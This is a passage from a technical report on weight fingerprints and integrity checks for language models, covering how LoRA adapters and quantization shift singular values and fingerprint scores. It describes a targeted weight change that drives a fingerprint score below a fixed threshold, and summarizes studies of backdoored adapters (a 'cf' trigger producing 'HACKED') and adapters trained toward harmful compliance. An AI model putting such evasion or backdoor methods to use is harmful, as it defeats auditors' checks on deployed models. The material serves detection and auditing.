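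### Effect on singular values

A limit called Weyl's bound covers every singular value of the adapted matrix. If *s*ᵢ(*M*) is the *i*th largest singular value of a matrix *M*, then

|*s*ᵢ(*W* + Δ*W*) − *s*ᵢ(*W*)| ≤ *s*₁(Δ*W*)

The *i*th singular value of *W* is the distance from *W* to the nearest matrix of rank less than *i*, where the distance between two matrices is the largest singular value of their difference. Adding Δ*W* moves *W* by a distance of *s*₁(Δ*W*), so its distance from any other matrix, and therefore each of its singular values, changes by at most *s*₁(Δ*W*).

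How much of this allowance an update uses depends on its direction. Each singular value has a pair of unit vectors, **v**ᵢ on the input side and **u**ᵢ on the output side, and *s*ᵢ = **u**ᵢᵀ*W***v**ᵢ. A small update also rotates these vectors slightly, but the rotation affects the singular value only in proportion to the square of the update. To first order, then,

*s*ᵢ(*W* + Δ*W*) ≈ *s*ᵢ(*W*) + **u**ᵢᵀΔ*W***v**ᵢ

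A 2 by 2 matrix with 10 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 10 and 5. Adding 0.5 to the first diagonal entry raises the larger singular value to 10.5, the largest shift a change of that size can cause. Adding 0.5 to the top right entry instead is a change of the same size, but **u**ᵢᵀΔ*W***v**ᵢ is then zero for both singular values, so they move only to about 10.017 and 4.992.

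Unlike Weyl's bound, the first-order formula is reliable only when neighboring singular values are far apart compared with the update, and in language models they usually aren't. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) checked a standard condition for bounding the rotation of singular vectors on 9,840 matrix-adapter pairs. It failed on every pair because the gaps at the top of the spectrum were too small.

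The number of directions in an update matters as well. Consider three updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, all with Frobenius norm *F*:

- A rank-1 update has a single nonzero singular value, so that value is *F*.
- A rank-16 update with equal singular values has 16*s*² = *F*², so each is *F*/4.
- Gaussian noise has entries of typical size *F*/4,096. The largest singular value of a square random matrix is about 2√4,096 = 128 times the typical entry, which gives *F*/32.

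The rank-16 update can therefore move a singular value up to eight times as far as noise of the same total size. In practice the gap is much wider if the update aligns with the matrix's top singular vectors, because the first-order shift from noise, **u**ᵢᵀΔ*W***v**ᵢ, is typically only about *F*/4,096.

An update with a relative size of only 1% or 2% can noticeably change a singular value because the norm of *W* is spread over 4,096 of them. Their root mean square is ‖*W*‖/64, or about 1.6% of the norm, so a rank-1 update with a relative size of 2% is stronger in its one direction than *W* is in a typical direction.

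### New singular directions after LoRA training

A strong enough update can add a direction that the original matrix did not have. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these additions intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original is below a chosen cutoff. They checked the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix in fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and found intruders in LoRA models with ranks as high as 256. They found almost none in models trained by full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight freely, or in a LoRA model with a rank of 2,048.

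An intruder dimension adds a new value near the top of the list of singular values and moves the smaller ones down a place. Fingerprints that use only the largest singular values could therefore change even when the cosine similarity between the original and adapted weights is nearly 1.

Xie and Alanwar calculate a critical strength from the original singular values of a matrix, and predict that an intruder will appear once the largest singular value of the update exceeds it. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices they tested, and for about 81% in six adapters that other people had trained and published. The share of matrices with intruders varied widely between base models. With rank-256 adapters, it was 91% in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama models, and zero in OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

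To separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size, they built artificial updates of equal norm and applied them to about 24 matrices from a Qwen model. An update concentrated in one direction unrelated to the matrix's own produced an intruder every time. An update concentrated along the matrix's strongest existing directions never did, however strong it was. Spreading the same norm over 16 directions tripled the strength needed to produce an intruder. This effect of spreading also explains the result for full fine-tuning, which in their tests spread its changes over roughly 350 to 400 directions, so that even the strongest stayed more than 100 times below the strength needed.

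An intruder is good evidence that someone has added a concentrated update, but a model without intruders may still contain an adapter, as with OLMo-2. Finding intruders also requires the original weights, with their dimensions in the same order as in the model being checked. *VeFA* (2025) criticizes the measure because a permutation alone changes the cosine similarity of singular vectors without any forgetting. A copy with reordered hidden dimensions could appear to have many intruders, so an examiner would have to undo the reordering first.

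### A change aimed at the GATE fingerprint

An update along the strongest existing directions creates no intruders, but it alters the largest singular values most efficiently. He and colleagues tested such updates against GATE, the fingerprint that measures how evenly the total of each gate matrix's 128 largest singular values is spread among them. They altered gate weights along one or four dominant singular directions, then compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version, a pair that normally scores 1.0000. As a control, they used Gaussian noise of the same relative size. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting held-out text.

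| Relative size of the change | GATE score, one direction | GATE score, four directions | GATE score, Gaussian noise | Rise in perplexity, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.996 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.981 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 0.929 | 0.652 | 1.000 | 12.4% |

At 2%, the cosine similarity of the altered matrices to their previous versions would be about 0.9998 in every column, yet the GATE scores range from 0.652 to 1.000. The four-direction change probably lowers the score more than the one-direction change because GATE adds up singular values. If a change of norm *F* is split equally over four directions, each singular value moves by *F*/2 and the total moves by 2*F*, twice as much as when the whole change goes into one direction.

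A score of 0.652 is well above 0.229, the highest score for any unrelated pair in their main test set, so a careful examiner would not mistake this copy for an independent model. A fixed threshold is easier to evade. When He et al. limited the loss of performance, a change selected at a 3% setting lowered the score to 0.891, below their example threshold of 0.9, and raised perplexity by only 3.1%.

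This targeted change requires computing the dominant directions of the gate matrices and deliberately altering the weights along them, which LoRA training is not designed to do. Ordinary further training changed the score much less, even when it was extensive. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialized for programming, scored 0.973 against Qwen2.5-7B. The test was also limited to one pair of models and one random seed. But a copier could still make the change on purpose, and because it has a rank of four, it would fit in a small adapter.

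### Adapters kept in a separate file

When the adapter stays in its own file, the server computes *W***x** and (α/*r*)*B*(*A***x**) for each input **x** and adds the results. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same output as the merged matrix. The base file is unchanged, so its hash and any fingerprint computed from it still match the reference exactly, as with the third suspect in the earlier example.

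Separate adapters take up less storage than several merged models and are quicker to swap. vLLM, a program for serving language models, can run a base model with separate adapters. Merging an adapter into the model makes it faster than running the adapter separately. In one test by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Scale-QLoRA*), a separate adapter added 5.6% to the time taken to process a prompt and 24% to the time taken to generate text.

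For a model served with a separate adapter, an integrity check has to cover the base weights, the adapter's weights, α, *r*, and the rule for assigning adapters to requests. The value of α is easy to overlook because it is a single number in a configuration file. Xie and Alanwar varied only the strength of a rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.3 at half the intended strength, 7.2 at the intended strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. All four models have the same base file and the same *A* and *B*, so hashes of the weight files alone would not distinguish a working model from a ruined one. A signed manifest that includes the configuration file would reveal the edit on disk, but it can't show which settings the server loaded.

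An examiner who has both files can also merge them and fingerprint the result. The merged weights may behave differently from the two files used together, because merging rounds the weights to the base file's format. Li and colleagues found that merging in the obvious way cut the accuracy of a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B at sorting banking questions from 93.0% to 55.6%. A company that has tested and approved a base model with a separate adapter should not assume that the approval covers the merged copy.

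### Comparing one adapter with another

An adapter is a set of weights, so it can have its own fingerprint. An examiner can read Δ*W* from the adapter's file. If the adapter has been merged into the base model, an examiner who has the original base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover Δ*W*, apart from rounding.

The comparison has to use the product *BA*, because *A* and *B* are not unique. As Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) note in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, any invertible *r* by *r* matrix *C* gives

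*BA* = (*BC*)(*C*⁻¹*A*)

Replacing *B* with *BC* and *A* with *C*⁻¹*A*, for any invertible matrix *C*, leaves the adapter's behavior unchanged. Even a *C* that only reorders the columns of *B* and the matching rows of *A* can make an entry-by-entry comparison of the factors fail. The same ambiguity complicates combining adapters. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging the *A* and *B* matrices separately, since the factors of different adapters may not correspond.

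Working with the product does not require building the full matrix. With *c* = α/*r* for each adapter, the dot product of two updates is

Δ*W*₁ · Δ*W*₂ = *c*₁*c*₂ tr[(*B*₁ᵀ*B*₂)(*A*₂*A*₁ᵀ)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For rank-16 adapters, both brackets are 16 by 16 tables. There is a similar shortcut for singular values, which Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They write *B* as *Q*₁*R*₁ and *A*ᵀ as *Q*₂*R*₂, where the columns of each *Q* are perpendicular and have length 1, and each *R* is a 16 by 16 matrix. Then *BA* = *Q*₁(*R*₁*R*₂ᵀ)*Q*₂ᵀ. Multiplying by the *Q* matrices does not stretch anything, so the nonzero singular values of *BA* are those of the small matrix in the middle.

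Two adapters with similar training can have a low cosine similarity. *Mostly Reading* (2026) considers two adapters that receive the same training signal but start from different random *A* matrices. If those matrices stay close to their starting values, the expected cosine similarity is about *r* divided by the width of the input, or 0.002 for the adapters in that paper at a width of 4,096. The similarity is low because each adapter's update acts on a different random set of input directions. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that two adapters learned different things.

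### What an adapter's own fingerprint can reveal

Kawamoto and colleagues trained 168 adapters on seven CLIP models, which match images with text, using eight image-classification tasks and three runs for each combination. Pairs of runs on the same base model and task had an average cosine similarity of 0.424, about 20 times the *r*-over-width estimate, so the *A* matrices must have moved toward shared directions. The average was 0.014 for the same base model and different tasks, and 0.0002 for different base models and the same task.

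These differences are enough to identify the base model. Matching each adapter to the base whose reference adapters were closest to it in direction, on average, gave the right base for all 168 adapters, even when none of the reference adapters came from the same task. The sizes and singular values of the updates also identified every base when the tasks matched, but across tasks their accuracy fell to 26% and 24%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven models.

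Identifying a particular adapter is harder. Kawamoto and colleagues added several adapters together, compressed the sum, and tested whether it contained a given registered adapter. Their tests perfectly separated sums with the adapter from sums without it. But when the sums without it contained an independently trained adapter for the same base model and task, the best test detected only 52% of the sums with the registered adapter, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A high score may therefore mean only that someone trained a similar adapter independently.

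He, Chen and colleagues, in *LoRA-Hash* (a different team from the one behind GATE), address copying on sites where people share adapters for image generators. Platforms that rely on SHA-256 miss altered copies. Their alternative works in four steps:

1. Compute *BA* for every adapted layer, normalize the entries within each layer, and join them into one long list.
2. Cut the list into segments of equal length and find the largest and smallest entry in each.
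3. Record a 1 if a segment's largest entry exceeds the next segment's, and a 0 otherwise. Do the same for the smallest entries.
4. Compare two adapters by the share of these bits that differ, and report a copy if it is at or below about 4%.

The hashes of unrelated adapters should differ in about half their bits. LoRA-Hash relies on the largest entries because pruning or adding a little noise mostly affects the many entries near zero. It was tested on 500 adapters for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 11 disguised versions of each, 6,000 in all. Among unrelated adapters, it found 99.4% of the copies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a harder test designed to find its limits, it found only 51% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its AUC in that test, the chance that it rates a random copy as more suspicious than a random non-copy, was 0.917. Hashing *A* and *B* directly instead of their product reduced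 the AUC to 0.553, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The tests did not include copies that had been trained further.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried to detect from an adapter's weights whether it had been trained to add a backdoor, such as making the model output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". They computed five statistics for each of the four attention updates in a single layer, including the largest singular value, the total norm and the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values. A classifier trained on these 20 numbers correctly sorted 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models. The norm and the largest singular value were the least informative of the five statistics, and measures of how concentrated the update was did better. Each base model needed its own classifier, and the test assumed that attackers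 were not trying to evade it.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a company worried about altered refusals. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some on ordinary good answers and others on human preference data with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favor the harmful or the unhelpful answer. Models with adapters trained toward harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for those with ordinary adapters. A classifier that used the norms, singular values and singular directions of the weight updates separated the groups perfectly, though the main test set had only 11 adapters. In a pilot with six adapters, the size of the updates alone was not enough to distinguish training toward harmful answers from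 training toward unhelpful ones.

The classifier had learned from preference-trained adapters, and it failed completely on adapters made another way. Paul built ten without any training by writing directions taken from the model's activations straight into the LoRA matrices. The classifier rated all ten as healthier than every preference-trained adapter. Few people would deploy these ten, because they also stopped the model from producing coherent text. But the result means that a clean score from such a classifier is weak evidence about an adapter whose training method is unknown.

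## How quantization changes a weight fingerprint

Quantization changes nearly every weight it rounds, but the changes are small and point in no particular direction. At 4 bits, plain rounding lowers the cosine similarity between a model and its quantized copy only to about 0.994. The storage format is a bigger obstacle to fingerprinting. Quantized files contain packed integers and scales, and some methods also reorder, stretch or rotate the weights, so comparing the stored numbers directly may show no resemblance between the two models.

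### The size of the rounding error

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups, often of 128, gives each group its own grid of evenly spaced values, and rounds each weight to the nearest one. A symmetric 4-bit grid has codes from −7 to 7, so the step *q* between neighboring values is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.

For example, a group of only four weights might be 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. Dividing them by a scale of 0.10 and rounding gives the codes 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores the codes and the scale. Multiplying the codes by the scale gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, which have a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original weights.

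No error can exceed *q*/2, because another grid value would then be closer. If the errors spread evenly between −*q*/2 and *q*/2, their mean square is

(1/*q*) ∫ *e*² d*e* = *q*²/12, integrating from −*q*/2 to *q*/2

and the root-mean-square error is *q*/√12, or about 0.29*q*.

If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation *s*, the largest of 128 weights is typically about 2.8*s*. At 4 bits the step is 2.8*s*/7 = 0.40*s*, which gives an error of 0.115*s*. At 8 bits the codes run up to 127, so the step is 0.022*s* and the error is 0.006*s*.

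Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, derive a general formula for the ratio of signal to rounding noise. In decibels, and leaving out small corrections for how the scale is stored, it is

4.78 + 6.02*b* − 20 log₁₀ *κ*

where *b* is the number of bits and *κ* is the group's largest weight divided by its root-mean-square weight. Each extra bit adds 6.02 decibels, which halves the error. The formula treats the largest 4-bit code as 8, and so gives an error of 0.10*s* for the same group. *MixFP4* (2026) repeats the derivation with the exact value, 7. Roughly 0.11*s* is a fair summary of the two results.

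These estimates assume that the weights are independent and Gaussian, that the errors are unrelated to the weights, and that the file stores each scale accurately. Real weights are only roughly Gaussian. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) found that the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have heavier tails than a Gaussian and fit a Laplace distribution well. The largest of 128 Laplace weights averages about 3.8*s*, which would raise the 4-bit error to 0.16*s* and lower the cosine similarity to 0.988.

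Many "4-bit" files also contain more than 4 bits per weight. In *QuantiBias*, a study of quantization and social bias, Ferrara (2026) divided the size of each model's stored weights by its number of parameters and found that a build of Qwen3.6-27B labeled 4-bit had 5.24 bits per weight, because such builds keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. This may explain why the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B in Bin Adil and Aamir's test scored 0.998 instead of 0.994. Its 4.4-gigabyte file holds about seven billion weights, or roughly five bits per weight, and halving the 4-bit error gives a similarity of about 0.998.

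### Effect on each kind of fingerprint

Quantizing a model changes every cryptographic hash of its weights, even at 8 bits. A hash can still identify a quantized copy if the examiner has a reference hash for that exact copy. An examiner who knows the quantization method and settings could also quantize the approved model again and compare the results. This is easiest with round-to-nearest, which needs no data. GPTQ and AWQ, two other common methods, adjust their rounding using sample text. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each and recorded the random seed that selected them. An examiner without the same passages could not expect to reproduce the file, and even with them, small differences in arithmetic between machines might change some of the quantized values.

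As with an adapter, cosine similarity depends on the relative size of the error. The 11% error of a 4-bit copy gives a similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.11²), or about 0.994, and the 0.6% error of an 8-bit copy gives 0.99998. Fine-tuning moved the weights of Nous-Hermes by roughly 2%, so it is closer to its parent than a 4-bit copy is, but farther than an 8-bit copy. Both quantized copies still score far above unrelated models.

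Quantization spreads noise across the singular values. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 4-bit rounding error behaves roughly like a random matrix with entries of typical size 0.11*s*. Its largest singular value is about 128 × 0.11*s* = 14*s*, and by Weyl's bound no singular value of the original can move farther than that. The root mean square of the original singular values is 64*s*. As with the Gaussian noise considered earlier, the largest singular values usually move much less than the bound allows. The singular directions are less stable, because a little noise can rotate them a long way where neighboring singular values are nearly equal.

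Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured how 8-bit and 4-bit quantization affect the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. Their first score takes the Frobenius norm of each layer's matrices and correlates the two models' norms across layers. It stayed at 1.000 at both precisions. This is expected, because 4-bit rounding multiplies every norm by about √(1 + 0.11²) = 1.006, and multiplying every norm by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

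The second score compares the 256 strongest directions of each matrix. It was 0.947 for the 8-bit copy and 0.357 for the 4-bit copy, or 0.937 and 0.115 for the gate matrices alone. The score averages only the three worst-aligned directions in the worst-aligned layers, so it can be low even if the strongest of the 256 did not move. The worst-aligned directions probably rank near 256th, where a small disturbance can swap one direction for the next.

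The second score looks more useful for an integrity check because it changes with rounding, but it does not show what caused a change. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored 0.823 and 0.208 against their own base models, and the 4-bit copy's score of 0.357 lies between them.

### GPTQ and AWQ

GPTQ aims to preserve each layer's outputs, even if some weights have to move farther. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, used it to quantize models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours of processor time. For a layer with weights *W* and sample inputs *X*, it looks for quantized weights *Ŵ* that make

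‖*XŴ* − *XW*‖²

as small as possible. It rounds the matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far.

A weight may therefore have moved before its own rounding, and its total error can exceed *q*/2. On any given grid, round-to-nearest changes the weights the least, so GPTQ must change them at least as much. GPTQ still often preserves performance better. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, GPTQ caused less degradation than AWQ or round-to-nearest.

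GPTQ can also process the most influential columns first. In the original version of this option, the software shuffles the columns before grouping them, and the server has to account for the shuffle while running the model. Egiazarian and colleagues report that this reduces speed by 10% to 20%. Their variant fixes the groups first and restores the original column order afterwards, so the finished file needs no special handling.

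Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large inputs. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks the corresponding inputs to compensate. In the four-weight example, the last weight, 0.04, rounded to 0. If AWQ doubles that weight to 0.08, it rounds to 0.10. Halving the input then makes it act like a weight of 0.05, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

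The software usually builds the compensating factor into the preceding part of the model, such as the gains of a normalization layer. The stored matrix then differs from the original even before rounding. This could affect the GATE fingerprint, which has no protection against such scaling. In their published tests of quantized models, He and colleagues covered only GPTQ.

### Rotations

A few unusually large weights can force a whole group onto a coarse grid. Methods such as QuaRot, SpinQuant and MR-GPTQ, a variant of GPTQ, spread large values out by rotating the weights before they round them. If *H* is a rotation, then

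(*WH*)(*XH*)ᵀ = *WHH*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *WX*ᵀ

so rotating the weights and the inputs together leaves the output unchanged, apart from rounding. A common choice for *H* is the Hadamard transform, which combines numbers using only additions, subtractions and a fixed scale. For two weights *a* and *b*, it gives (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. The pair (8, 0) becomes about (5.66, 5.66), which has the same length but no outlier.

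For typical weights, the cosine similarity between a matrix *W* and its rotated version *WH* is close to zero, so the two look unrelated when compared entry by entry. Rotation does not change the singular values, so a spectral fingerprint can survive it. The fingerprint may still change if the software multiplies the normalization gains into the matrix before rotating it.

MR-GPTQ rotates small blocks of weights, while QuaRot can fold most of its rotations into the model permanently. AWM's pairing of columns cannot undo a rotation of the whole hidden dimension, so someone who used a method that rotates this way only to save memory could defeat that fingerprint by accident.

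An examiner can easily reverse a standard Hadamard transform. SpinQuant learns its rotations during an extra training step, so the examiner would need to obtain or estimate the learned matrix. If both models' embeddings are available, the examiner can estimate it by solving a standard least-squares problem for the rotation that best maps one set onto the other.

### Floating-point formats

Newer hardware can calculate directly with 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are closer together near zero. The positive 4-bit values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the step grows from 0.5 to 2. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors support two formats that use these values. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights a power-of-two scale. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 weights an 8-bit floating-point scale and adds another scale for the whole matrix.

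In the four-weight example, mapping the largest weight, 0.70, to 6 gives a scale of about 0.117. The second weight, −0.31, becomes −0.35, which is less accurate than on the integer grid, and 0.04 becomes 0.058 instead of the integer grid's 0. With MXFP4, rounding the scale up to a power of two gives 0.125, which changes even the largest weight, from 0.70 to 0.75.

The table shows the estimated error for Gaussian weights. The floating-point rows use formulas from Chen and colleagues, and the integer rows assume a 16-bit scale for each group.

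| Format | Weights per scale | Bits per weight, with scales | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 128 | 8.125 | 0.6% | 0.99998 |
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8.25 | 2.6% | 0.9997 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | about 9% | 0.996 |
| 4-bit integer | 128 | 4.125 | about 11% | 0.994 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | about 12% | 0.993 |

The two 8-bit formats differ by a factor of four in how far they move the weights. MXFP8 uses some of its bits to cover a wide range of magnitudes, which leaves fewer for precision. The number of bits in a file's name is therefore a weak guide to how far the weights have moved.

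Mixed builds quantize different weights to different precisions. In one "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B, Ferrara found nine types of quantization, with 2.14 bits per weight in the feed-forward layers and 3.55 in attention. If each extra bit halves the error, the relative error in the feed-forward matrices would be about 2.7 times that in the attention matrices. A fingerprint based on the feed-forward gate matrices would therefore contain much more noise than one based on attention matrices from the same file.

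### Recovering weights that can be compared

Before comparing a quantized model with its parent, an examiner has to reverse the storage format:

1. Unpack the codes. Software often packs eight 4-bit codes into one 32-bit integer.
2. Subtract any offset from each code and multiply by the scale for its group.
3. Restore the column order, if the quantizer changed it.
4. Reverse any stretching or rotation, including factors stored in neighboring layers.

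Packing alone rules out a direct comparison, because it can turn a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into one with 512 rows and 4,096 columns. Ignoring the scales would also make different groups of weights look equal. A second group with weights of 0.070, −0.031, 0.012 and 0.004 has the same codes as the first example (7, −3, 1 and 0), although its weights are ten times smaller.

None of these steps recovers the rounding error, because many slightly different weights round to the same codes. The result is a set of full-size matrices that approximate the original weights.

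### Measured scores for quantized models

Published results for three fingerprints show how much quantization can affect them. PCS compares weights directly, ICS compares products of matrices, and GATE uses singular values.

| Fingerprint | Model | Quantized copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Falcon3-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-1.7B | GPTQ | Not applicable |
| ICS | Falcon3-7B | GPTQ | 0.9993 |
| ICS | OLMo-2-7B | GPTQ | 0.0070 |
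| ICS | Qwen3-1.7B | GPTQ | 0.9795 |
| GATE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.9256 |
| GATE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPTQ, 8-bit | 0.9108 |

The PCS and ICS results come from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which treats PCS as unusable on GPTQ models because their stored weights can't be compared directly. This limit comes from the file format, so PCS should score around 0.99 on unpacked weights in the original order.

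Rounding also cannot explain OLMo-2-7B's ICS score of 0.007. If both matrices in a product have errors of 11%, their similarity to the original product should still be about 0.99, and the other two models scored close to that. An error at right angles to the original would have to be about 140 times the original's size to lower the score to 0.007. The same copy scored 0.892 on TrFP, which compares activations, so the quantized model still processed its inputs much as its parent did. A problem in the conversion or something unusual about OLMo-2's matrix products is more likely. The paper calls the result unstable but doesn't give a cause.

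Rounding error does not explain the GATE scores well. The 8-bit copy scored slightly lower than the 4-bit one, although it has much less rounding error. Both scored below the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had 1.000 against its base model. In He and colleagues' attack test, Gaussian noise did not lower the score even at 2%, and plain 8-bit rounding adds only about 0.6%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B whose name indicates 50% pruning also scored 1.000. A step that both GPTQ files went through, such as the conversion of their packed weights, would fit the scores better. This is a guess, because the paper does not describe that conversion and there is only one copy at each bit width.

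GATE's lowest score drops to 0.032 with sixteen depth groups, but this is weak evidence about quantization. Each average then covers only one or two layers, so a small shift in one layer affects it more. However, He and colleagues don't name the model that scored 0.032. It may have been the Mistral copy with six layers removed, since its layers would fall into different groups.

Fingerprints that require running the model can be fragile too. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) describes one that maps where a model goes after a repeated token. When the weights were quantized with one scale per output channel, a coarser scheme than deployed models use, the map's agreement with the original was 0.90 at 8 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. Even reading the same weights in a 16-bit format instead of a 32-bit one changed 2% of the map for one model and 80% for another. An examiner therefore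 has to compute the reference and suspect fingerprints at the same precision.

### Changes in behavior

The size of the change in a model's weights poorly predicts how much its answers change. Egiazarian and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on four benchmarks. With plain rounding, 8-bit integers preserved 99.7% of the original average score and 8-bit floating-point numbers preserved 99.6%, although their estimated weight errors differ greatly. With MXFP4, plain rounding preserved 87.8%, while MR-GPTQ preserved 93.3%. MR-GPTQ produces a more faithful model than plain rounding, even though its weights look much less like the originals until someone reverses the rotation.

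Benchmark averages can also miss changes that matter to users. Ferrara tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B ranging from 16 bits per weight down to 1.13. The standard safety results barely changed. The model refused 97.9% of directly harmful requests at 16 bits and 97.7% at 1.13 bits, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes fell from 97.2% to 96.8%.

The quantized versions had passed the usual checks. Ferrara then asked them open questions in eight languages, such as how a landlord should deal with late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged. An independent AI judge found stereotypes that the questions had not asked for in 23.8% of the answers at 5.24 bits, 26.7% at 2.79 bits and 26.6% at 1.13 bits.

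This test does not establish that quantization caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara did not run the open questions on the 16-bit model. Evidence that stronger compression makes the problem worse is also mixed. The rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8% when scored by a second judge from the same family as the model, but it was nearly flat when scored by the independent judge. On a separate benchmark that asked models to continue biased text, both judges' scores showed more bias at 2.79 bits than at 5.24. Ferrara treats the rise as provisional.

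In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) provide the missing comparison with full precision, though for other models. They compared the answers of ten models, question by question, with those of 50 quantized versions. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score, because switches in opposite directions canceled out. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others. Behavior changed four to six times as much in the 4-bit models as in the 8-bit models, much less than the roughly eighteenfold difference in rounding error.

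Ferrara proposes that rounding changes an answer only when the model was close to choosing something else. Safety training makes a model much more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request than to comply, but the model may be only slightly more likely to avoid a stereotype in an open-ended answer than to use one. Hua and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change.

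In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested and should record that version's precision and configuration. A company that has approved only a 16-bit checkpoint would therefore need to test the 4-bit copy separately, with open questions as well as refusal tests, even if a fingerprint confirms that the copy was derived from the approved checkpoint.

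## The smallest change a weight check can detect

An integrity check on a quantized model must accept the rounding a company has approved and reject any other change. If the company has kept only a short fingerprint, ordinary differences between approved copies can hide an adapter that changes the weights by several percent. An examiner who has the original weights can sometimes detect an update of a fraction of a percent, and one who can also reproduce the quantization exactly can detect a single altered value.

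### Permitted variants and false alarms

Suppose the company in the earlier example has approved several 4-bit builds of its model. It has kept a scattered sample of the original weights and scores each suspect file by its cosine similarity to that sample. By the earlier estimates, an MXFP4 build would score about 0.993, a 4-bit integer build 0.994, an NVFP4 build 0.996, and a mixed build with five bits per weight 0.998. The standard deviation of these four scores is about 0.002.

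Someone then merges a forbidden adapter with a relative size of 2% into the model and quantizes the result in one of the approved ways. If the update and the rounding error are orthogonal, their squares add. The 4-bit integer build now scores

1 / √(1 + 0.11² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.9938

instead of 0.9940. The scores of the other builds fall by about the same amount, 0.0002, which is a tenth of a standard deviation.

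If approved builds' scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their mean gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The adapter moves the scores a tenth of a standard deviation closer to that threshold. With *Z* as a standard normal variable, the chance of catching an altered build is

P(*Z* < −1.645 + 0.1) = P(*Z* < −1.545) ≈ 6%

The check therefore flags altered builds barely more often than approved ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would catch 1.3% of altered builds. To catch 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate, the score must shift by about 2.5 standard deviations, which in this example requires an adapter with a relative size of roughly 10%. Running the check again doesn't help, because the same file always gets the same score.

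The company can improve the check by requiring each file to declare its format and setting a separate threshold for each format. If the scores of builds in one format had a standard deviation of 0.0002, the same adapter would shift the score by one standard deviation, and the check would catch 26% of altered files. Four builds are too few to set this threshold reliably, because Thakur and Khoury's rule requires nineteen comparable builds for a 5% false-alarm rate.

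Real scores show the same overlap. He and colleagues used GATE to test two GPTQ copies, which scored 0.926 and 0.911. A company that approved both copies would have to accept scores as low as 0.911, so it would also accept the researchers' deliberate four-direction change of 1%, which scored 0.921.

### Rebuilding the approved file

An examiner with the original weights and a reproducible quantizer can avoid the statistics by rebuilding the approved file and comparing it with the suspect one byte by byte. A single changed value is then enough to fail the suspect file. The comparison will miss a forbidden update that disappears completely in rounding, but in that case the stored model is identical to the approved one.

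The quantizer has to be exactly the same. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of several NVFP4 quantizers and found that no two matched bit for bit. Even among tools that round to the nearest value, the choice of tool changed accuracy by about one percentage point on the task they measured. An examiner using a different version could therefore reject a legitimate file. The company can avoid this by building the approved files itself and storing their hashes.

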